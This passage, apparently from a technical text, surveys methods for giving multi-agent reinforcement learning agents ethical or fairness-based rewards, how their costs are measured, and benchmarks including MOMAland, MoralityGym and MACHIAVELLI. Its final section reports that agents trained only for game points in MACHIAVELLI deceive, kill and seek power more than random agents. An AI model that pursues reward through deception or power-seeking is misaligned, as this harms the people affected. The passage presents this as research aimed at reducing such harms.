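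Most tasks have no single action that counts as cooperating. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) therefore defines a dilemma in terms of whole policies, each classed as cooperating or defecting. A Markov game is a sequential social dilemma if agents do better when all cooperate than when all defect, a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors, and there is some temptation to defect. The temptation can be greed, when defecting earns more reward than cooperating while most others cooperate, or fear, when it earns more while most others defect. The prisoner's dilemma has both, and the stag hunt from an earlier section has only fear.

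### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues gave their agents a dislike of inequality. They adapted a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt published in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. Agent i, one of N agents, learns from the reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0),

where rᵢ is its task reward and the sums run over all the other agents j. The α term lowers the reward when others are ahead, which the researchers compare to envy. The β term lowers it when the agent itself is ahead, which they compare to guilt.

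The quantity e is a running total of an agent's recent rewards. At each step, the total is multiplied by a constant factor and the new reward is added. If the factor were 0.9, an apple eaten ten steps ago would still count for about 35% of its original reward. Without this smoothing, an agent would incur a guilt penalty whenever it ate an apple and no other agent ate one at the same step.

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, e is just the reward. An agent that defects against a cooperator gets 5 − 5β, so it does better to cooperate if β is above 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating gets −5α, which is never more than 0, while defecting gets 1. Guilt therefore turns the prisoner's dilemma into a kind of stag hunt, where cooperating is worthwhile only if the other agent also cooperates.

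Envy makes this cooperation more fragile. With β at 0.6 and no envy (α = 0), an agent does best to cooperate if its partner cooperates more than half the time. If α is 1, this threshold rises to 86 per cent. Envy can help only if it leads agents to punish defectors.

Hughes and colleagues tested both terms on groups of five agents in two games. Each apple gave a reward of 1, and an agent could fine another, which reduced its own reward by 1 and the other agent's by 50.

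- In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody removes waste from a river. Cleaning earns nothing, and an agent that is cleaning can't pick apples.
- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are other apples nearby. An empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of regrowth at each step if it has at least three apples near it, 0.5 per cent if it has one, and none if it has no apples near it.

Selfish agents did poorly in both Cleanup and Harvest. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two of the five agents regularly cleaned the river and the group collected many apples. Envy did not help there, since fining an agent doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent was enough to preserve the apples by fining agents that took too many. The group lost a huge amount of reward to these fines.

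The timing of the extra reward also mattered. Overharvesting brings apples now and scarcity much later, and learning algorithms are bad at connecting the scarcity to the overharvesting. Guilt and envy change an agent's reward straight away, and when the researchers delayed them, the benefit disappeared.

These results are eight years old. Hughes and colleagues pointed out at the time that guilt solved Cleanup only if nearly all the agents had it, because a selfish agent could leave the cleaning to the guilty ones.

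### Agents with unequal prospects

Inequity aversion assumes that an agent with less has been treated badly. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this assumption can backfire. In its version of the prisoner's dilemma, the rewards are years in prison, and agent B serves five extra years for an earlier conviction, whatever happens in the game.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
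|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A: −1, B: −6 | A: −3, B: −5 |
| A defects | A: 0, B: −8 | A: −2, B: −7 |

When both cooperate, B is five years worse off than A. If B defects, it shortens its own sentence by one year and narrows the gap to two years. With the envy term, B gains 1 + 3α from defecting instead of 1, so envy increases the incentive to harm a cooperating partner.

Demir and colleagues correct this by measuring how well each agent is doing within its own range:

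(e − lowest e so far) ÷ (highest e so far − lowest e so far)

On this scale, both prisoners score 0.67 for mutual cooperation, and neither has reason to envy the other. The researchers also give a larger social term to agents with more influence over the others, and let agents share what they know about agents that are out of sight.

They tested the changes in Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 per apple and five earning 1.5. Under ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners lost so much reward for being behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took all the apples. Under a related method that rewards agents for staying near a target ratio between their own and others' rewards, the low earners targeted the high earners with a beam that temporarily removed them from the game. With the corrections, both groups cooperated and the attacks were no longer one-sided.

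Comparing each agent with its own best performance makes sense when agents' rewards are on different scales, but it can hide which agents are in need. In the apple grid, a weak gatherer might have eight apples, two fewer than it needs to survive, while a strong gatherer has 34. If both are close to the most they have ever had, the corrected comparison would treat them as equally well off, and the strong gatherer would have no incentive to share.

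### Estimating what others receive

Hughes and colleagues let every agent see the others' smoothed rewards at every step. This is easy in a simulation, but companies are unlikely to share such data about their agents. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026) try to do without shared reward data. Each agent learns to predict its own rewards, then uses those predictions to estimate other agents' rewards from what it sees them do. An agent that has learned that eating an apple gives it a reward of 1 will assume that any other agent that eats one also gets 1.

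The estimates can include what another agent is likely to earn soon. This matters in Clean Up (the same game as Cleanup, on a different map), because an agent that has just cleaned the river appears to have earned little, even though apples are about to grow for it. Agents that had a strong aversion to being ahead and saw only the true rewards so far stopped eating apples.

Mohamed and colleagues trained groups of five agents eight times for each kind of reward. If the agents shared the cleaning equally, the two poorest would do 40 per cent of it.

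| What the agents learned from | Total return | Poorest agent's return | Cleaning done by the two poorest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 248 | 5 | not given |
| Own reward plus a share of the others' true rewards | 1,530 | 0 | 96% |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 964 | 96 | at least 71% |
| Inequity aversion, estimated present and future rewards | 1,353 | 252 | 51% |

The agents that valued the others' rewards produced six times as much as selfish agents, but their poorest member ended up with nothing. Their reward did not distinguish between a group that shared the work and one in which some agents cleaned and others ate. Agents using inequity aversion with estimates produced about 12 per cent less in total but shared both the apples and the work much more evenly.

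Inequity aversion did badly in a seven-agent version of Harvest. With true rewards, the groups averaged a total of −1,935, compared with 211 for selfish agents, because they fined one another. Results varied so much between training runs that the exact average means little. Still, they show that the punishment that preserved the apples in 2018 can also become excessive.

The method still requires each agent to see the others' observations and actions during training. When agents could see only a small area around themselves, the inequity-averse groups collapsed in Clean Up because the estimates of future rewards were misleading. Mohamed and colleagues found a different approach more robust in this case. It leaves the agent's reward unchanged and makes actions more likely if they coincide with others doing better than expected.

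### Rewards modelled on moral theories

All the agents in those groups had the same kind of social preference. In *Modeling Moral Choices in Social Dilemmas with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023) studied interactions between agents with different values. They replaced the game's payoffs with rewards based on deontology (duty ethics), virtue ethics and utilitarianism, a form of consequentialism that counts the consequences for everyone.

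Their prisoner's dilemma gives each agent a reward of 3 for mutual cooperation and 2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Pairs of agents played 10,000 rounds using Q-learning, each seeing what both had done in the previous round. The researchers repeated this 100 times for every pairing. The table shows the agents' behaviour at the end of training.

| Agent | Reward in each round | Outcome against a selfish agent |
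|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Its own payoff | Both defect |
| Utilitarian | Sum of both payoffs | Always exploited |
| Deontological | −5 for defecting against an agent that has just cooperated, otherwise 0 | Always exploited |
| Virtue (equality) | 1 − difference between the payoffs ÷ their sum | Both defect |
| Virtue (kindness) | 5 for cooperating, otherwise 0 | Always exploited |
| Virtue (mixed) | Half equality, half kindness | Always exploited |

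The four types that the selfish agent exploited always cooperated with one another. Against a selfish agent, they earned 1 per round instead of the 2 they could have earned by defecting. The selfish agent earned 4 instead of 2, so the pair's total was 5, compared with 4 under mutual defection. A utilitarian agent is rewarded only for this total, so it does better by continuing to cooperate.

The deontological agent's constant cooperation probably reflects how the program breaks ties. The norm forbids defecting against a cooperator but doesn't require cooperating with a defector, and both actions earn 0 against an agent that always defects. All the estimates in the Q-table started at 0, so those for the two actions should have stayed tied. If ties favoured defection, the same norm would produce an agent that cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors.

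The equality agent avoids being exploited because cooperating with a defector creates inequality. But it gets the same reward for mutual defection as for mutual cooperation, since both give equal payoffs. Two equality agents ended up defecting in half the runs, although the researchers report that such pairs slowly learned to cooperate with longer training.

Exploitation was less common in games with weaker temptations. In a volunteer's dilemma, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, selfish agents exploited the cooperative types in 56 or 57 per cent of runs. In a stag hunt, they did so in at most 43 per cent.

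### Choosing partners

Agents in these experiments could not avoid a partner that exploited them, but in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2024), agents could choose their partners. Each agent in a population of 16 saw what every other agent had done in its last game and picked one to play with. The study also added malicious counterparts of the moral types, such as an agent rewarded for defecting against cooperators. Each population had eight agents of one type and one of each of the other eight types. Some types of moral agent steered selfish agents towards cooperating.

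This can happen because defectors lose partners. With the payoffs in this section's first table, a defector earns 5 from each cooperator it meets, but only 1 if the cooperators avoid it and it has to play with other defectors. Cooperators that find one another earn 3. Earlier simulations showed that even purely selfish agents can learn to cooperate if they can also learn whom to play with. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) describes mathematically how the choice of partners changes the rewards that agents learn from.

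Reputation can have a similar effect, but this depends on how the majority behaves. *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* studies agents that act on one another's reputations in populations divided into a majority and a minority. When the majority defected, the minority did too, but a defecting minority did not lead the majority to defect. The norms for judging behaviour within and between the groups also determined whether cooperation was fair to both.

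Partner choice protects moral agents only if a better partner is available and they can see how others have behaved. Two delivery robots that meet in a narrow corridor, for example, cannot choose other partners.

### Fair welfare functions

Instead of adding a social term to each agent's own reward, a designer can write one formula for how well the whole group is doing and train every agent to raise it. The generalised Gini welfare function sorts the agents' returns from lowest to highest and gives the lowest the most weight:

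W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ, with u₁ ≤ u₂ ≤ … ≤ uₙ and w₁ ≥ w₂ ≥ … ≥ wₙ.

If the weights are equal and add up to 1, W is the average return. If all the weight is on u₁, W depends only on the poorest agent's return. Between these extremes, W rises whenever one agent gains and nobody loses. If the weights strictly decrease, W also rises when a richer agent gives something to a poorer one and doesn't end up the poorer of the two.

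Another option is Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the agents' returns, which is close to zero if any agent has almost nothing. Mohamed and colleagues used it to compare agents and choose training settings, but not as a reward. Their results for three agents in Clean Up show how much the choice of formula matters. The last column shows the published returns combined using Gini weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

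| What the agents learned from | Returns, richest to poorest | Total | Nash welfare | Generalised Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 172, 153, 48 | 373 | 105 | 104 |
| Own reward plus a share of the others' | 585, 425, 0 | 1,010 | 62 | 239 |
| Inequity aversion, true rewards | 361, 243, 216 | 820 | 265 | 249 |

The group with the highest total ranks last on Nash welfare, behind the selfish agents, because one of its members has nothing. It ranks second on the generalised Gini with these weights, slightly behind the inequity-averse group. A designer who considers that too lenient can put more weight on the poorest agent.

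The weights also affect whether an agent lets others exploit it. In this section's first table, a cooperator that meets a defector gets 0 and the defector gets 5. If the worse-off agent has weight w and the other has weight 1 − w, the group's welfare is 5(1 − w), compared with 1 under mutual defection. An agent that maximises welfare therefore cooperates with a defector if w is below 0.8 and defects if it is above. Strongly egalitarian agents are harder to exploit, but two of them can get stuck in mutual defection, as two equality agents can.

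The choice between judging average returns and judging each episode, described in the last section, also matters here. In a game called Escape Room, three of five agents must each lose 1 point to hold a lever so that the other two can leave and gain 10 each. Rewards within an episode therefore can't be equal, but agents that took turns would average 3.4 each. A welfare function applied to average returns gives taking turns a higher score than having the same three agents always hold the lever, but one applied to each episode separately scores the two equally.

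In most of the successful groups that Mohamed and colleagues trained on Escape Room, the same three agents took the loss every time. The researchers then recorded each agent's past returns and reduced the reward for further gains if the agent had been ahead. In the most successful version, the poorest agent's average rose from −1 to 1.27, while the total fell from 17 to 13.1 because the agents did not always coordinate.

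Mohamed and colleagues describe another 2026 method that combines altruism and fairness in a single utility function and applies it to the agents' expected future returns. The method still requires access to the other agents' rewards.

Hughes and colleagues also note that when every agent is trained on the group's welfare, an agent may get credit for what others do and learn to contribute little. This problem gets worse as the group grows.

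### Compared with an ethical weight

In the prisoner's dilemma, a designer could instead penalise each defection by 1 and multiply the penalty by an ethical weight, without using the other agent's reward. Any weight above 2 makes cooperating dominant, since it then gives a higher reward than defecting whether the other agent cooperates (3 against 5 minus the weight) or defects (0 against 1 minus the weight).

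Inequity aversion can't make cooperating dominant in this game for any values of α and β, because a lone cooperator never gets more than 0. A utilitarian reward can, because cooperating raises the sum of the payoffs whatever the other agent does. However, an agent must know the other agent's payoff to calculate this reward.

Rewards that depend on others' returns better reflect help or harm that the designer didn't foresee. In the five-agent gathering game, they would have included the poor gatherers' losses when the good gatherers learned to collect apples faster. However, inequity aversion would not have given strict priority to the poor gatherers' survival, because α and β only set how much of its own return an agent will give up to reduce inequality.

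The other difference is who has to adopt the reward. If each owner chooses their own agent's reward, an owner who cares only about the task does best to leave out the social term and let the agent earn 5 from every cooperator. A designer who controls the environment could avoid this by calculating the social term and adding it to every agent's reward. The agents would then all learn to cooperate if the reward were utilitarian, but with inequity aversion, mutual defection would remain an equilibrium.

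## Measuring what ethical behaviour costs, and who pays

When researchers added the ethical reward to the five-agent gathering game in 2024, the two good gatherers lost a combined 44 points of task return and the three poor gatherers gained a combined 617. The group gained 573 points overall, but the owner of the good gatherer that lost 32 points might still object.

The cost of ethics to agent i is the gap between its task returns in two groups of agents:

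costᵢ = V0ᵢ(all agents trained on the task alone) − V0ᵢ(all agents trained with the ethical reward)

A positive cost is a loss and a negative one is a gain. The cost depends heavily on what ethical behaviour is compared with. In the last section's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators earn 3 each and two selfish learners earn 1 each, so cooperation costs each agent −2. But an agent that defected while its partner went on cooperating would earn 5, and compared with that, cooperation costs 2. An owner deciding whether to enter an ethical environment needs the first figure, while a designer choosing the ethical weight needs the second, because the weight has to outweigh that gain from defecting.

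### Percentages and discounting

Dividing the drop in return by the original return gives the relative loss. In the earlier examples, it was 87 per cent for the agent that took rubbish to the bin, 40 per cent for the car that avoided pedestrians and bumps, and about 16 per cent in Craftax. These percentages depend as much on the tasks and their discount factors as on the ethics, so they are not directly comparable.

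Percentages are also not meaningful when returns are negative. One good gatherer's return in the 2024 test fell from −92.82 to −124.56, a loss of 34 per cent. Giving every agent an extra point at each of the 500 steps would not have changed the best behaviour or the absolute loss of 31.74, but the returns would have been 407.18 and 375.44, a loss of 8 per cent.

Discounting can hide almost all of the reward an agent loses by behaving ethically. In the two-agent gathering game, the earliest donation in the runs that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues plotted came at step 96, when a reward adds less than a billionth of its face value to the discounted return measured from the start. Donating would therefore barely lower that return, even in a game where the better gatherer gave away half its apples. Undiscounted totals are more informative here.

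### The two-agent game under several measures

The next table takes the average apple counts from the two-agent game and works out what each agent gained or lost.

| | Task reward only | Box of 1 | Box of 5 | Box of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better gatherer's apples | 34.5 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 14.6 |
| Better gatherer's loss | – | 7.0 (20%) | 13.1 (38%) | 19.9 (58%) |
| Weaker gatherer's apples | 8.5 | 15.5 | 15.1 | 12.4 |
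| Weaker gatherer's gain | – | 7.0 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| Held by both agents | 43.0 | 43.0 | 36.5 | 27.0 |
| Held by both, plus the box | 43.0 | 44.0 | 41.5 | 41.9 |
| Both survive | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gini ratio | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.08 |

With the smallest box, the ethical reward moved seven apples from one agent to the other and wasted almost nothing. With a box of five, the better gatherer lost two apples for every one the weaker gatherer gained, and with a box of 15 it lost five for every one. The agents gathered about as many apples as before but left up to 15 in the box, because they were rewarded for donating whether or not the donation met a need.

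Survival is the easiest measure to understand, but it is the same for all three boxes because both agents already survive every time with a box of one. It also doesn't show how much of the better gatherer's loss was necessary. The weaker gatherer averaged 8.5 apples without help and needed ten, so a couple of apples per game would probably have been enough, but the better gatherer gave up at least seven.

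The Gini ratio ranks the box of 15 first, although both agents have fewer apples than with a box of one. Philosophers call this levelling down: inequality falls because the better-off lose, and nobody gains. For n agents, the version that Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use is

G = (sum of the differences between all pairs of agents) ÷ ((n − 1) × total).

The ratio includes a correction for small groups. Without the correction, the ratio for two agents could not exceed 0.5, so corrected and uncorrected figures are not comparable.

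The Gini ratio also requires quantities that can't be negative, such as numbers of apples. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues report five learned task returns for the five-agent game with two good gatherers, and three of them are negative. Putting all five into the formula gives 2.3, though the ratio should not exceed 1.

The box of one scores best on the worst-off agent's return, with 15.5 apples for the weaker gatherer. This measure would also have shown the lone poor gatherer's loss in the other five-agent setting, which the survival rate did not. But it leaves out every other agent's return. Moving from a box of one to a box of five barely affects the weaker gatherer but takes six more apples from the better one.

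The ethical return does not reflect this waste. Donors had earned about 10.4 in ethical reward for the 14.9 apples that lay unused in the largest box. The reward for a good deed can also offset the penalty for a violation, so that the total does not reveal the violation.

Counting violations separately avoids that problem, but a violation rate doesn't include failures to help. In the 2024 test, one agent that was good at gathering and trained only on the task had an ethical return of −0.28, which suggests that it took an apple it didn't need in fewer than one episode in three. It behaved well by that standard, but the five agents never all survived.

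### Apples and task return

Apple counts leave out the penalty for each step an agent spends hungry. They are still a reasonable substitute for the better gatherer's task reward, but they greatly understate the weaker gatherer's benefit. In the plotted run with the smallest box, the weaker gatherer stopped taking apples at step 183, presumably because it had reached ten. If it had stayed hungry until step 400, it would have lost another 217 points. Measured by total task reward, its gain may be many times the better gatherer's loss of seven apples.

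The counts are also uncertain. The better gatherer loses 7.0 apples with the smallest box, give or take about 2.4, based on the spread across the 50 simulations. The weaker gatherer's figures of 15.5 and 15.1 are too close to distinguish. These margins don't include any variation between training runs.

### Scoring a whole front

Each comparison so far has been between two sets of policies. Researchers who want to show every available trade-off compute an approximate Pareto front. They then need a way to compare the fronts that different algorithms find. The most common score is the hypervolume. With two objectives, this is the area that the front dominates, measured from a reference point that is at least as bad as every policy on both objectives.

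In the first section's example, outcome 2 has a task return of 8 and an ethical return of 5, and outcome 4 has 4 and 10. With the reference point at (0, 0), these two policies dominate rectangles with areas of 8 × 5 = 40 and 4 × 10 = 40. The rectangles overlap in an area of 4 × 5 = 20, so the hypervolume is 40 + 40 − 20 = 60.

Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024), in *MOMAland*, warn that compressing a front into one number always introduces bias, and they recommend using several scores. One of these is expected utility, which is the best weighted sum on the front, averaged over many random choices of weights for the two objectives. *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses hypervolume and expected utility, along with sparsity, which adds up the squared gaps between neighbouring policies on the front. Lower sparsity means the policies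 are more evenly spread.

These scores can disagree. Suppose one algorithm finds outcomes 1 and 4 from the same example, and another finds outcomes 2 and 3.

| | Outcomes 1 and 4 | Outcomes 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Task and ethical returns | (10, 0) and (4, 10) | (8, 5) and (6, 6) |
| Hypervolume | 40 | 46 |
| Expected utility, all weights equally likely | 8.1 | 6.7 |
| Sparsity (lower is better) | 136 | 5 |
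| Includes the best-ethical policy | Yes | No |

The algorithm that missed the best-ethical policy scores better on both hypervolume and sparsity. Outcome 1, the fully selfish policy, adds nothing to the hypervolume because its ethical return is no better than the reference point's. Moving the reference point down to (0, −5) would reverse the hypervolume ranking, with 90 for the algorithm that found the best-ethical policy and 86 for the one that missed it.

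A designer who gives ethics strict priority has little use for these scores. They need only the difference in task performance between the best policy for the task and the best-ethical policy. The rest of the Pareto front matters only to a designer willing to compromise on ethics.

### Several agents, several curves

A single agent's policy can be plotted as a point on a chart when there are two objectives. A joint policy for five agents has ten returns, two for each agent, and may be Pareto-optimal for one agent but dominated for another. In the pond example, suppose both agents wade in to save the child. The near agent gets a task return of 8 and an ethical return of 1, and none of its alternatives dominates that result. The far agent gets 8 and 0, which is dominated because it could have walked on and received 10 and 0. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent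 Decision Making*, point out that a joint policy can even be the only Pareto-optimal one for one agent and dominated for another.

Each agent could have its own curve, showing the trade-offs available to it while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Because the curve changes with those policies, a designer would need one for every combination of them. Summing the agents' returns gives a single curve for the group but hides which agents lose task performance.

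Each ethical weight can also correspond to more than one point, because the agents may learn any of several Nash equilibria. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) calls this the problem of equilibrium selection and notes that reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that the agents earn as much as they could. Felten and colleagues mention that some games have no Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium for some combinations of the agents' preferences.

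In the earlier stag hunt, mutual cooperation (4 each) and mutual defection (3 each) are both equilibria, both with no ethical reward and with one weighted at 0.1. If the hunters trained only on the task happened to defect and those trained with the ethical reward cooperated, the measured cost of ethics would be −1. If the outcomes were reversed, the cost would be 1. Neither number would measure the effect of the ethical reward, because chance would determine which equilibrium each group reached.

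Chance can also decide which agent loses task reward. Suppose two agents stand equally far from the drowning child, and the ethical weight is 3. An agent does better to wade in if the other walks on (11 against 10), and to walk on if the other wades in (10 against an expected 9.5). There are therefore two equilibria, each with one rescuer. The rescuer loses 2 on its task and the other agent loses nothing. If each equilibrium appeared in half the training runs, each agent's average loss would be 1, although neither agent loses 1 in any run.

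The better gatherer lost the five extra apples under the lexicographic algorithm because that algorithm learned imperfectly, not because ethical behaviour required it. A comparison between selfish and ethical agents is therefore fair only if both use the same algorithm and train for equally long.

Lin and colleagues add that hypervolume and average utility can give a high score to policies that aren't stable. In one of their tests, two predators share the reward for a catch, but each is penalized for its own movement, so each has an incentive to let the other chase. A pair that hunts together may score well until one of them learns to stay put. Lin and colleagues therefore also measure how much an agent could gain if it alone changed its policy. If no agent can gain more than a small amount ε, the joint policy is an ε-approximate Nash equilibrium. In an ethical environment, this measure would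 show how much each agent could still gain by acting selfishly.

### Starting from what people want

Rădulescu and colleagues suggest choosing among these measures with what they call the utility-based approach. The designer starts by asking how much each combination of returns is worth to the people who will live with the outcome. A utility function maps the returns to that worth, and the designer uses it to decide what the agents should optimise and what counts as a solution.

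In one example, two commuters each choose between a taxi, which takes 10 minutes and costs 20, and a train, which takes 30 minutes and costs 5. If both take the taxi, they split the fare. Whether that outcome is good depends on how each commuter values time and money, and on whether they judge each trip or the average over a month.

In the gathering game, how much an owner loses to ethical behaviour also depends on what the owner wants. With a box of 15, the better gatherer's owner loses 58 per cent of the revenue if the apples are for sale, but loses nothing if the agent only has to survive, because it still has more than it needs. The weaker gatherer's owner gains either way, but an owner who only wants the agent to survive cares much more about survival rising from 40 to 100 per cent than about the extra apples.

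Rădulescu and colleagues classify problems by who receives the rewards and whose utility counts. The agents may share a team reward or receive individual ones. The aim may be to serve the team, serve each agent's own user, or maximise social welfare as judged by an outsider, such as a government that cares about both pollution and waiting times in traffic. Rădulescu and colleagues exclude the combination of individual rewards and team utility as unrealistic, which leaves five combinations. The gathering game has individual rewards and a designer who judges the overall outcome, so a suitable measure has to combine the agents' returns according to the designer's view of fairness.

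On one modest view of fairness, a more equal division of a given total is better. This view leads to Lorenz dominance, which compares outcomes by sorting the agents' returns from lowest to highest and adding them up one at a time. One outcome Lorenz-dominates another if each of its running totals is at least as high and at least one is higher. For two agents, the running totals are the poorer agent's apples and the two agents' combined apples.

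| | Poorer agent | Both agents |
|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 8.5 | 43.0 |
| Box of 1 | 15.5 | 43.0 |
| Box of 5 | 15.1 | 36.5 |
| Box of 15 | 12.4 | 27.0 |

The box of one dominates all the others. Any designer who wants the agents to hold more apples, and prefers equal shares of the same total, should choose it, however strongly they feel about equality. It ranks below the larger boxes on the Gini ratio because that measure ignores the total. The choice could change if the apples in the box had a later use, such as a reserve for a bad season, but the simulations ended before the agents could need them.

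Such clear results are probably rare. When no outcome dominates, the designer still has to decide how much of the total to give up to benefit the poorest, and a utility function only makes that decision explicit. Rădulescu and colleagues discuss payments that would stop owners from misstating what they want, but these usually require near-optimal policies and exactly stated preferences, which learning agents and their owners can rarely provide.

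### What MOMAland measures

Standard benchmarks would make results from different research groups easier to compare. MOMAland is the first collection of benchmarks for problems with several agents and several objectives. It has more than ten environments, including ones where drones surround a target without colliding, walkers carry a package quickly but steadily, and tourists choose a section of beach. It also includes multi-objective versions of board games such as Connect 4.

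Felten and colleagues also provide baseline algorithms. In the package-carrying task, where the walkers share a reward, they trained a team at each of 20 evenly spaced weights. In the run with the highest hypervolume, only four of the 20 policies were undominated. In the beach task, the tourists again settled on a poor outcome. Their average reward was higher at the start of training, when they were exploring at random, than after they had learned.

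The closest parallel to an ethical reward is the toll in a road network with 4,200 drivers and a shortcut. If every driver minimises travel time, they all take the shortcut and the average time is 18. If nobody takes it and they divide equally between the other two routes, the average is 15. The drivers' second objective is to save money, and the toll reflects the delay each driver causes to others. Drivers that gave weight only to time learned the slower outcome, while those that gave the toll at least half the weight learned the faster one. Adding the second objective therefore shortened journeys, so it would be wrong to assume a trade-off between the two objectives in this network.

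MOMAland has no environment with an explicitly moral objective, and its metrics for evaluating Pareto fronts are designed for teams that share a reward. Felten and colleagues say there are few if any established ways to evaluate a set of equilibria when agents have separate rewards and nobody knows their owners' preferences. Rădulescu and colleagues had described this as an open question in their survey five years earlier. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues want to test their method beyond the gathering game, but say researchers must first build more multi-agent environments with ethical objectives.

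### What MoralityGym measures

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measures moral behaviour in much more detail, but for one agent at a time. Its 98 small grid worlds are based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless somebody intervenes. The agent's task is to reach a goal square. The benchmark keeps the task reward separate from a moral cost, which increases when the agent breaks norms or allows harm.

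The designer ranks the norms in a "morality chain". Each norm gets a score from 0 to 1, and the overall score is a weighted average in which each norm far outweighs all those below it. With two norms and the suggested settings, the weights are 200 and 1.

In one scenario, a trolley is about to kill five people. The agent can do nothing, divert the trolley so that it kills three others, or push one bystander in front of it, which kills the bystander and saves the five. The paper's definitions give these overall scores:

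| Choice | Deaths | Score if avoiding personal harm ranks first | Score if minimising deaths ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Divert the trolley | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push the bystander | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

When avoiding personal harm ranks first, a difference of two lives changes the score by only 0.002. Because the ranking is strict, a score close to 1 gives little information about the lower-ranked norms, so Rosen and colleagues also report the norms separately.

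Of the four training methods compared, PPO with a fixed penalty for moral cost did best in all 14 combinations of scenario and morality chain, with scores from 0.786 to 0.996. Constrained Policy Optimisation, which limits moral cost directly, usually came second. Ordinary PPO, trained only on the task, did worse than an agent that acted at random in 12 of the 14 combinations. A version of PPO with a Lagrange multiplier did worse than the random agent in 13, even though its permitted moral cost was set to zero.

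A high score doesn't always indicate moral skill. In one scenario where the agent could sacrifice itself, the random agent scored 0.955 and Constrained Policy Optimisation scored 0.849. The top norm was to avoid personally harming a human, and an agent that moves at random probably seldom pushes anyone.

The results tables omit task returns, although the software calculates them, so readers cannot tell how much task performance the best agents gave up to behave well. Results for individual norms suggest that the loss was sometimes large. In the self-sacrifice scenarios, agents trained to reduce moral cost protected people and animals almost perfectly but often failed to protect themselves. According to the extended version of *MoralityGym* (2026), an agent loses 100 points if it comes to harm, as much as it earns for reaching its goal. The same version reports that the researchers trained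 with three random seeds and used only one penalty weight, 50, for the winning method, so a trade-off curve cannot be drawn from the results.

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games discussed in the next section, reports both reward and harm, but it tests one agent at a time. A multi-agent benchmark would need to show what each agent gains and loses.

### What to report

The gathering studies report some of the information needed to judge the trade-off, but none reports all of it. A sound report would include:

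- each agent's task return and ethical return, without discounting and before any weighting, alongside totals for the group
- two comparisons, one with a group trained on the task alone by the same algorithm, and one with a single selfish agent among ethical ones
- the worst-off agent's return, and a direct measure of need, such as the number of steps each agent spends hungry
- violations and good deeds as separate counts
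- results for several weights, including the lowest one that works
- several training runs, with different equilibria listed separately instead of averaged together
- the most that any agent could gain by changing its policy alone.

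## Whether the methods carry over to language-model agents

An agent in the gathering game starts with no skills and learns everything from its rewards. A language-model agent, such as a program that writes software or books appointments, has already been trained by its developer to follow instructions and refuse some harmful requests. The people who deploy it usually don't change its parameters. It acts by writing text and calling software tools.

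Ethical embedding works because a learning algorithm keeps adjusting the agent's policy to raise R0 + w·Re. A deployed language model doesn't adjust itself this way. If the environment offers a reward of 0.7 for a donation, the model receives it only as text, in its instructions or in a message after it acts, and its response depends on its earlier training. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) found that unmodified models cooperated more in economic games than self-interested players would and responded little to changes in the incentives. A weight calculated for a reward-maximising agent may therefore have little effect on such models.

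A designer can still train the model further on a moral reward, correct its choices as it makes them, or change the text and tools it works with.

### The MACHIAVELLI games

Alexander Pan and colleagues published the MACHIAVELLI benchmark in 2023. It consists of 134 text-based games with more than 572,000 scenarios, in which the player reads a passage and picks an action from a list. The actions are labelled with the points they earn and the harm they do, including ethical violations such as deception and killing, losses to other characters' well-being, and gains in the player's own power. Pan and colleagues found that agents trained to maximise points behaved less ethically and sought more power.

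They also trained agents with an "artificial conscience", a model that predicts how harmful each action is. When the predicted harm exceeds a threshold, the training program subtracts a penalty from the action's estimated value. The size of the penalty works like an ethical weight, except that the designer picks it by hand.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, compared these agents with their own method on ten of the games. The table gives points as a percentage of those available, and harms as a percentage of those caused by an agent that picks actions at random.

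| Agent | Points | All violations | Deception | Killing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 142 | 162 |
| Trained with artificial conscience | 27.7 | 106 | 98 | 102 |
| Steered after training, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 79 | 101 |
| Steered after training, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 65 | 50 |
| Language model, ordinary prompt | 12.8 | 104 | 107 | 81 |
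| Language model, ethical prompt | 12.4 | 97 | 108 | 77 |

The artificial conscience removed about 90 per cent of the agent's violations beyond the random agent's level, and the agent lost only 7 per cent of its points. The language model was LLaMA 2 7B, a small model from 2023 that scored barely more points than the random agent, so its response to the ethical prompt is weak evidence of how current models would respond.

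### Steering an agent after training

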